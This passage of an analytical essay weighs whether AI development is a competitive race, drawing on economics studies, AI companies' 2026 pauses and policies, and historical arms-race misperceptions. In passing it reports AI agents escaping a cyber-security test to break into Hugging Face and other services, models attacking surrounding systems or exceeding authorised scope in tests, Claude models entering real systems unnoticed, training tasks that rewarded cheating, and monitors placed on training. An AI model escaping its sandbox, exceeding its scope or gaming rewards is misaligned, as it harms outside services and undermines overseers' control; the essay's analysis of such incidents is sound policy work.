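Important proteins may be harder to solve, which would lower quality even without racing. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that map a wide variety of proteins. Only about 20% of these groups' structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other teams', so they have less reason to care about being first. If difficulty explained the whole pattern, quality should fall as steeply with importance in their work as in other teams' work. It falls less steeply, which suggests that competition is part of the cause. The comparison isn't perfect, because these groups could also differ in their equipment or methods, which might help them most with the hardest proteins.

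Hill and Stein tested this more directly with a survey experiment that randomly varied how competitive a project appeared to researchers in several fields. The researchers reported working faster and doing fewer quality checks when they thought a project was very competitive. This design nearly isolates the effect of competition, although people may behave differently in a laboratory than they say they do in a survey.

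Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but improving a structure usually takes an entirely new experiment, and repeating a typical one costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein put the total cost of improving rushed structures since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. It would have been cheaper for the first teams to take more time. AI developers could likewise fix some mistakes after release, but not a disaster that ends the race.

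### Car inspections and hospitals

Competition can also lower standards when nobody is racing to finish first. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests from more than 11,000 test centres. Centres with more competitors nearby passed vehicles at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Areas with many test centres may differ in other ways that affect the pass rate, but the lost customers show that centres had a reason to be lenient, since drivers who want a pass can go to a rival.

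Competition had the opposite effect in English hospitals. In 2006 the government introduced a reform to make hospitals compete for patients at a fixed price for each treatment. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper compared changes after the reform in places where hospitals had nearby rivals with those in places where they had few. Where competition was possible, patients became less likely to die and went home sooner, and treating them cost no more. Because the study follows the same hospitals before and after the reform, lasting differences between areas can't easily explain the result.

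Hospital prices were fixed, and rules also limited what test centres could charge, so price rules alone can't explain why the two cases differed. Firms that can't compete on price have to offer more of what customers want. Patients want to recover, which gave hospitals a reason to improve their care, but test centres had a reason to ignore failures because drivers want to pass. If hospitals had been free to cut their prices, some might have attracted patients that way and saved money on care that patients couldn't judge.

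The effect of competition on safety also depends on who suffers from poor quality. Patients have a strong reason to choose a good hospital because they bear the consequences of a bad one. A driver, however, benefits when a polluting car passes its emissions test, while everyone nearby breathes the exhaust. More choice among test centres makes this externality worse because it helps drivers find the most lenient one.

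The protein studies also show that making quality visible is not enough to prevent rushed work if buyers or colleagues reward something else. Every structure in the Protein Data Bank has a quality score, yet scientists rush because much of the credit goes to whoever is first. The hospitals differed from the other two cases in several ways, so these studies can't show which difference matters most.

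AI products combine these conditions. Customers soon notice if a programming assistant deletes files, and can switch to another company's product, so competition may well make such tools more reliable. But customers can't easily tell whether a developer has tested for rare, catastrophic failures, and would bear only a small part of the harm from one. For that kind of safety, AI is more like car inspections than hospitals. Publishing safety test results would help customers judge, but if customers and investors mainly reward whoever releases first, developers could still have the same reason to rush as the biologists.

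## What do AI developers' own decisions show?

AI companies' own decisions since 2025 are more direct evidence of how they behave under competition than evidence about biologists and car inspectors. If rivalry compels developers to race, we would expect them to weaken their safeguards when rivals advance, and we would expect none to slow down alone. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have each done some things that fit this prediction and others that don't.

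### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of new models from months to days, under pressure to release them quickly. The race models predict this, but alone it is weak evidence for them. Automation may have made the tests faster, or OpenAI may have decided that its models weren't dangerous enough to need months of checks, and a company without rivals could have cut its testing for either reason.

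OpenAI's written policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. In the 2025 version, OpenAI said it might adjust those requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it added little to the overall danger.

Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026). Its stated reason was that the world could become less safe if "one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures" while others carried on. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a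 significant lead over a competitor. That condition resembles the 2013 model, in which the size of the leader's lead limits how cautious it can be.

Both policies make one company's precautions depend on another's conduct, but they don't establish the motive. A company might lower its standards because it would otherwise lose customers, or because it believes its own precautions prevent less harm once a rival has released an equally dangerous system. The second motive is close to the cancellation effect in the preemption model, and a company could have it without wanting to win. Rivalry is a cause in both cases, because the company would have kept the higher standard if the rival had not gone ahead. However, a company could also use a written exception to loosen its rules for some other reason, and the existence of an exception doesn't show that the company has used it.

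### Holding back without an agreement

Anthropic began holding back its strongest model, Mythos, in the same month that it withdrew its promise. The table lists the main cases in 2026 in which either company held back work, along with any downside the company described.

| Company | What it held back | How long | Cost the company described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos | February to June | "A significant chunk" of a lead of several months |
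| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments | About a month from April | – |
| OpenAI | Training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in summer; the largest run until 28 August | "Great cost and delays" to research |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in summer | – |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September | "Real competitive cost" |
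| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | – |
| Anthropic | First stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | A "very substantial" delay |

OpenAI's summer pause followed a security failure. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from one of its cyber-security tests and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, as it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Four days later,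 it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it judged its new flagship model, Astra, safe enough to release soon.

The pause was short, but OpenAI also accepted a lasting slowdown. Automated monitors now watch its most capable models whenever they train with tools, and OpenAI estimates that the monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the work they watch. With a fixed supply of chips, the company would get about a sixth less of that work done, or two months' worth a year. The overall loss is smaller because much of its computing needs no such monitoring. Even so, accepting this slowdown every month shows more willingness to fall behind than stopping for two weeks does.

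It is hard to tell what the delay achieved. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI credits several long-running projects for Astra's better behaviour, so the delay may have contributed little.

In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that shelves a trained model gives up sales after paying most of the costs, which a company compelled to race shouldn't do. But customers don't want a model that exceeds its authority, and OpenAI would take much of the blame for any damage, so a monopolist might have shelved it too.

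Anthropic's April freeze began before the public knew of any such incident. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's staff were building training environments, the practice tasks that models learn from, faster than they could check them, and some of these tasks rewarded cheating. The company froze all changes for about a month, rebuilt its review process and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

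The backlog shows how speed can weaken safety, although Anthropic doesn't blame rivals for the speed. The freeze may also have been less of a sacrifice than it seems. A model learns little that is useful from a broken task, so even a company that cared only about capability would have had some reason to make the same repairs.

In July, a rival's failure made Anthropic more careful. The office of US Representative Casar noted in a letter to Anthropic that the company began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The review found that Claude models had got into real computer systems during tests. The earliest case dated from April, and nobody had noticed it for about three months. Anthropic then paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them.

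These events also bear on the disagreement about warning shots. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that such an accident would not slow a race unless new rules followed, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model it could. Both companies slowed within weeks, before Congress had passed any. This favours Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only mildly. The companies had reason to expect investigations and lawsuits, which also change an accident's consequences for a developer, and OpenAI restarted its largest run less than six weeks after disclosing the attack. The preemption model is also about the final decision to deploy AGI, when a developer has much more to lose by waiting.

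### A delay that nothing had forced

Anthropic's November delay is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that competition forces developers to race. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced that it had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" and that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If the gap is three months, the delay equals nearly half of it.

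Outsiders have little way to check this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that the company alone decides when its security is sufficient. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues, which by Amodei's account makes up for some of the lost time.

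The best evidence that the delay is real comes from the document Anthropic filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Tech Trenches found that the company had already told investors in that filing that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic rescheduled something.

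The delay also looks less selfless because its main purpose was to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Anyone who steals the weights has the model, so a company that cared only about its lead would want to protect them too. Moving staff is a clearer sacrifice. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees are following.

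These cases contradict the strict claim that no developer can slow down alone, but they don't contradict the race models, several of which predict some restraint by a leader. In the 2013 model, a leader uses its lead to improve safety, which is how Amodei describes the decision to hold back Mythos. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may slow down until its rival catches up, if the danger is great enough. Restraint by a company that was level with its rivals or behind them would be more surprising, but it is hard to say who was ahead. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race, while the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI during the same quarter.

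The delays are also short compared with those the models support. Six weeks is about 3% of the time that Gan's common rule would add to a race among three companies. Gan's numbers are only illustrative, but even a delay ten times as long would be about 30% of that added time.

### Did rivals take advantage?

OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much ground by pausing training in the summer, which suggests that slowing down may not set a company back very far. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the share filing, reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the quarter before. This was slower growth than Anthropic was used to, and Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to the strength of Astra. OpenAI thus gained on Anthropic even though it had paused training.

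OpenAI's two-week pause is weak evidence that a developer loses little by holding back. Anthropic was holding back some of its own training at about the same time, so neither company continued at full speed while the other slowed down. OpenAI also announced the pause only after it was over, and rivals can neither exploit nor match a pause that they don't know about.

Google may have been better placed to gain in the autumn. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary and not a strong source, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. By Tech Trenches' count, Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and two more models on 9 November.

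None of these releases shows a company speeding up because another had slowed. The developers must have trained the models earlier, and Anthropic's delay affects a model that didn't yet exist. If rivals keep to their schedules while Anthropic waits, its competitive disadvantage will appear when the next generation of models comes out in 2027. The same applies to OpenAI's September pause. OpenAI says this pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

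### What insiders say about the race

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz describes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown. Anthropic says that many of its employees and some of its senior leaders signed it. Anthropic also says that a company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, but that preventing a race to the bottom across the field requires coordination between companies and government.

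In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that commercial incentives can drive such a race and that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face suggested that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that this lets others watch what Anthropic does but doesn't slow it down.

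A developer's appeal for everyone to slow down is weaker evidence about its incentives than it seems. In the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, a developer gains when its rival slows down, so it loses nothing by asking. An offer to accept binding limits is more informative because it suggests that the developer prefers shared restraint to a shared race. But developers have that preference in all three games, so the offer can't show which one the companies are playing.

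Amodei also had his own interest in the outcome. Karpf notes that Anthropic, which he considered ahead, was preparing to sell shares. A leader gains if a slowdown preserves everyone's position, and rules that only rich companies can follow may keep newcomers out. This doesn't make the argument wrong. OpenAI had less reason to want Anthropic's position preserved, yet its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed within days. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks.

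Amodei also gives a reason for earlier haste that doesn't involve rivals. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little from the models of the time about controlling later ones. Similarly, in Gan's model, a developer has no use for extra time if safety research achieves nothing with it. Amodei's belief is convenient for someone who was building AI in 2023, but a developer without rivals could have held it too.

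In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says competition can also raise standards, through a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. This resembles the English hospitals, which improved when patients could choose among them. The evidence is one executive's recollection, though, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to lead the race on safety, and that it induces others to join both races. Amodei partly concedes this, saying that being ahead gives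 Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field.

Anthropic described its incentives more bluntly to investors. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't manage this. Five weeks later, Amodei, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, called it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to attempt full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops the next model without people. The two positions are compatible if people stay involved, but a company that expects to lose without automation has a strong reason to keep reducing their role.

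### Other reasons to slow down

Rivalry pushes developers to move faster, so something else must explain the pauses. Security failures best explain OpenAI's pause. It stopped the kinds of work that had gone wrong and resumed each one as it put new controls in place. A developer without rivals would probably have done much the same after its agents broke into other companies. Security failures explain Anthropic's April freeze and November delay less well, although the company had found weaknesses that could have led to an incident.

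Legal and political exposure probably affected the timing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned it could be sued over harm caused by its models. Anthropic also told investors that an accident at any leading AI company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This shared risk gives each company a reason to be careful, but a stronger reason to want its rivals to be careful, because it bears the full burden of its own precautions and gets only part of the benefit. Pressure was also coming from Washington by late November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that control of Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. A company that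 expects new rules may volunteer to follow a mild version in the hope of shaping them.

The share offering explains the announcement better than it explains the delay. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, and Amodei's second essay appeared 11 days later. The shares rose about 7% that morning, although Tech Trenches concedes that index funds had to buy them that day anyway. But Anthropic had chosen the delay before it filed, and first disclosed the delay to investors as a risk. A company that had invented the delay to please investors would more likely have advertised it. However, the risk section was 93 pages long, and companies fill such sections with anything that might later lead to a lawsuit, so the delay's inclusion doesn't show that Anthropic expected it to cost much.

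The remaining explanation is sincere belief in the danger, which fits the November delay and the months in which Anthropic held back Mythos. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thinks it sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But one of his own proposals shows that people who believe in the danger still respond to rivals. He proposes a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Anthropic itself will now wait 14 days, which Lotz reports the company regards as an experiment and a small first step.

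The same person, with the same view of the danger, therefore recommends waiting at least four times as long when rivals must wait too. He may want to try a short wait first, and proposing a delay is easier than actually delaying. Still, this case is closer than any of the pauses to the comparison a causal claim needs, because what rivals do changes while his view of the danger stays the same.

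## Is AI development really a race?

Amodei's readiness to wait longer if his rivals must wait too suggests that he thinks he is in a race, but it doesn't show that he is right. By the definition used here, AI development is a race only if developers gain so much by being early, or lose so much by being late, that going faster is their best choice. The strongest argument that this condition holds combines profits, military power and AI that improves itself.

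### The case for a decisive lead

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. It predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. David Sacks, then the White House's leading AI official, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). On this view, an early leader keeps its profits because switching would be expensive for customers who have built on its chips and models.

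Other officials stress the consequences of losing. Vice President JD Vance has warned that Americans who pause for safety could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, holds that "speed wins" in military AI and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects these remarks to criticise them. President Trump's version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

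Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much fuller argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He draws on the Gulf War, in which American-led forces beat Iraq's army, then the world's fourth largest, in a 100-hour ground war. They lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000, and Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

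If a century of progress takes a decade, a three-year lead is worth 30 years of ordinary progress, but a two-month lead is worth less than two years. Aschenbrenner also claims that a lead of months could be decisive, which requires much faster progress at the critical moment. Self-improving AI is the proposed source of that speed. AI that helps with AI research produces better AI, which helps more, and the same loop could run through chip design and manufacture.

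Whether the loop makes a short lead valuable depends on how the rate of progress changes over time. Suppose that two developers follow the same path, one three months behind the other, and that the first doubling of capability takes a year. The table shows the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's when the leader completes its first, third and fifth doublings.

| Pace of progress | First doubling | Third doubling | Fifth doubling |
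|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes a year | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Each doubling takes half as long as the one before | 1.19 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before | 1.19 | 1.04 | 1.01 |

Under exponential growth, the leader's advantage stays at 19%. For it to widen, the growth rate itself has to keep rising, as in what AI researchers call an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think that AI coding agents may already be an early stage of one, though they call future progress highly uncertain. Arbel and Tokson expect something closer to the bottom row, with diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. Even in the middle row, the follower reaches any given capability exactly three months after the leader, unless the leader uses those months to stop the follower.

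China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage missile launchers and thousands of interceptors to stop any remaining missiles. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Nobody can test either view yet, and a government might act out of fear before anyone can.

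Aschenbrenner argues that speed can help safety by giving the United States a larger lead. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check its systems, but a two-month lead would leave it no margin. This matches the 2013 model's result that the leader's safety grows with its lead. Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty between close rivals fanciful, because either could break out of it and win within months.

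### Does winning pay?

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, accepts that developers are racing but doubts that speed serves even their selfish interests. She compares them to chess champions playing aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The champions are playing chess, but that doesn't make the event a chess tournament, and any of them who want a prize have a badly mistaken strategy.

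A variation on the Trojan horse story illustrates why speed might be a mistake. Several cities are racing to haul wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. The horses may be full of treasure or enemy soldiers. A city can't work out whether it should want a horse just from knowing that other cities are pulling them in. Grace made the same point in a 2023 article for Time, arguing that somebody can win an ordinary arms race, but the AI itself may be the winner of an AI race.

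She also listed what the answer depends on, including how much a slower pace improves safety, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger rises when another party speeds up. An example with invented numbers shows how these factors interact. Suppose that being first with a loyal superintelligence is worth 100 to a developer, and that a disloyal one is worth 0 to everybody. If both developers are careful, each has an even chance of being first, and the result is 90% likely to be loyal. A developer that races against a careful rival always finishes first, but its system is only 50% likely to be loyal. The table gives one developer's expected payoff for different chances of loyalty when both race and different values that each developer places on a rival's loyal superintelligence.

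| Value of rival's success | Chance of loyalty if both race | Both careful | I race, rival is careful | I am careful, rival races | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 63 | 50 | 20 | 35 | Whatever the rival does |
| 40 | 20% | 63 | 50 | 20 | 14 | Care |
| 0 | 20% | 45 | 50 | 0 | 10 | Racing |

In the middle row, developers who race are like the chess players, because they have no reason to race even if a rival does. The bottom row changes only the value of a rival's success, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. Vance's talk of enslavement and Aschenbrenner's fear of permanent dictatorship are, in effect, arguments for setting that value to 0. Someone who accepts these arguments will see a race where Grace may not, even if the two agree about how dangerous the technology is.

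Grace doesn't claim to know which row is right. She objects that people infer the incentives from the behaviour, then use the supposed race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on coordinating with rivals, who they assume can't be persuaded. She also compares developers who trust themselves too much to someone in a crowd on thin ice who sprints for riches on the far shore because he thinks he can do it more carefully than another person. The preemption model predicts the same behaviour from developers who each think their own system is the safest.

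### How long does a lead last?

Scott Alexander, who wrote the Moloch essay, questions whether winning would matter for long. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and Bill Gates got rich from electricity, cars and computers, but their success hardly changed the balance of power between countries, and every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were slightly less stealthy, and Alexander expects a two-year gap in AI to be more like that.

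Alexander makes an exception for a fast takeoff, in which an AI crosses some threshold and improves itself enormously within days or even overnight. A six-month lead could then be decisive. But he thinks nobody could keep control of an AI that rewrites itself many times in one night, so even then winning would be worthless without alignment. He accuses some advocates of racing of contradicting themselves by dismissing alignment because AI is just another technology, then saying there is no time for it because the country must win.

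Aschenbrenner avoids this dilemma by expecting an intelligence explosion that is quick enough for a lead to be decisive but slow enough for people to correct mistakes. This position is coherent but narrow, because a lead gives no time for safety if progress is much faster, and the follower catches up if it is much slower. Alexander's examples also apply better to countries than to companies. Edison's work did not make his descendants rulers of the world, but it made him rich, and the prospect of wealth may be enough to make a company hurry.

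The law professors Arbel and Tokson add that AI knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up may speed up its rivals too. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Rivals can also train their models on the answers that the leader's models give. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

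Arbel and Tokson concede that a few producers have kept their lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and know-how that nobody can copy from a published paper. AI developers also need factories and capital, in the form of chips and data centres, so leaked ideas alone don't let every rival catch up.

Aschenbrenner agrees that AI secrets leak. He wrote that China could trivially infiltrate American AI companies, and that someone could explain the key methods in an hour's phone call. He concludes that the companies must secure their secrets, while Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing gains little. Both conclusions can be right, because a country that races without securing its models helps its rival advance. On Aschenbrenner's premises, speed is therefore worth much less until security improves.

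Arbel and Tokson's best-known objection is that AI has no finish line. The United States won the space race when it put a flag on the Moon, but in AI there will always be a next model. They argue that a lasting win would require a country to use its temporary advantage to conquer or permanently cripple its rival, and that politicians who talk about winning should admit this. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* similarly asks what the winner plans to do during its year or two of superiority. Aschenbrenner's answer is that once it was clear the United States would win, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting rules on safety and proliferation. This assumes that China would trust the offer and wouldn't attack first.

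AI development can be a race even if it has no finish line. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model has no finish line, yet racing can still be each developer's best choice because a developer keeps earning more by staying ahead. An endless race may even be more dangerous, since no developer ever reaches a point at which it can safely slow down. But the lack of a finish line does undermine the idea that one sprint would make up for the risks taken along the way.

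### Is China racing for the same thing?

The idea of a race assumes that the rivals want the same thing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, titled his book chapter on the story of a US–China race for decisive advantage "The Most Dangerous Fiction". In The Wire China in 2025, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that China isn't racing towards AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close, and its leaders had not made AGI a national target. They wanted AI to raise productivity and help the economy move away from cheap exports.

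Policy documents up to the spring of 2026 mostly support this. According to Transformer, the AI+ Initiative, China's main national AI strategy, focuses on spreading AI through industry and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. In the Five-Year Plan released in March 2026, the government mentions general AI but promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which is how Alexander thinks about it too. The government has also made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

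This evidence has gaps. The Transformer article's author has written a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two accounts aren't independent, although the article also quotes several other China specialists. Published plans wouldn't reveal a secret programme. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The article argues that Chinese companies spend far less on it, and contrasts the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft has put into OpenAI. But that compares a start-up with the best-funded partnership in the industry and leaves out Alibaba, which is much richer than Zhipu. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, so the government evidently thinks their knowledge is worth guarding.

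The two governments are also more alike than they appear. The United States has no state project to build AGI either, although a congressional commission recommended one in 2024. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea that AGI is imminent "a distraction", and Sacks defines winning in terms of market share. If China's lack of an official AGI programme shows that China isn't racing, then the American government is hardly racing either. The two countries differ in what their private companies are doing and how much money those companies have.

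There is less disagreement about whether a race is under way than the rhetoric suggests. Rendall and colleagues write in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that a race to AGI is under way. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI, which implies that he thought it hadn't yet. His case for racing rests on a forecast that China will join in, which could come true partly because the United States acted on it.

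### The German bomb and the missile gap

Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) recounts two cases in which governments raced against imaginary rivals. It draws on the historians Richard Rhodes and Adam Tooze and on Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND in the 1950s.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt to urge work on an atomic bomb. They feared that Germany, whose scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, would build one first. Roosevelt approved a programme in October 1941. In June 1942 Hitler's government decided against its own. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Raw materials and workers were also scarce, and arms factories needed them more, according to Belfield, who cites Tooze. The Americans achieved their first chain reaction six months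 later, so they did most of their work on the bomb after the German threat had gone.

When the Manhattan Project began, its scientists had no way of knowing that Germany was not close to building a bomb. By late 1944 they had good reason to think there was no German bomb, but only one of them, Joseph Rotblat, resigned over it. Fear of a race with Germany explains why many of them joined the project, but not why they stayed. By then the project had its own momentum, and the war with Japan was not over.

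The "missile gap" of the late 1950s, which Emery-Xu and colleagues use to show the danger of secrecy, followed a similar course. In the summer of 1958 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles within about three years, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. When a new estimate in June 1961 put the number at four, Ellsberg realised that the Soviet Union had passed up its only chance of a disarming first strike. This undermined his work's underlying assumption that the Soviet Union was bent on conquest. Officials classified the estimate above top secret, and the American build-up continued.

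Readers of Belfield's essay raised two fair objections. The first was that he relied on hindsight. They argued that in 1939 a Nazi bomb was a real possibility, and so terrible that the scientists were right to guard against it. Belfield agrees, and says the lesson is to keep checking. The second was that he had picked cases that suit his argument. States have also underestimated their rivals, as when American experts expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build a bomb. Belfield accepts this too, and offers his stories as a warning, not as evidence of how often people overestimate their rivals.

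### How a false belief makes itself true

The mistaken race with Germany helped to start a real one with the Soviet Union. Soviet spies stole a great deal from the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the war. Belfield guesses that nuclear weapons might otherwise have arrived as much as a decade later. He gives an even clearer example from the 1970s. The Soviet Union assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons and, at least partly for that reason, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, although the United States had in fact shut its own programme down.

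In the stag hunt, a game theory model, a developer that wrongly expects its rival to race will race, and the rival's best reply is then to race too, so the false belief becomes true. This doesn't happen in the prisoner's dilemma or chicken. People who worry that talk of an AI race will create one are therefore assuming that both sides would prefer mutual restraint to winning, which Aschenbrenner would probably deny.

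Arbel and Tokson think the process may already be at work, as each country's investment looks like aggression to the other. There is little direct evidence of an effect on Chinese policy. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the American plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. That is one person's remark, but it describes the mechanism well, since the race talk weakened the people who wanted restraint.

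Some people who spread the belief also profit from it. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. Aschenbrenner went on to start a hedge fund that invests in chips, energy and data centres, the things his essays urged America to build. His investments don't refute his argument, and he may well have made them because he believed it. But these incentives mean the belief could spread and persist without good evidence, as belief in the missile gap did.

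### Companies without a final prize

Companies compete with each other even if the race between countries is partly imaginary. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say in The Wire China that American companies are racing each other to AGI and using China as the justification. These companies are under pressure now, whether or not the race would leave one of them with a decisive lead, because a company that falls behind may lose customers this quarter, and then investors and staff.

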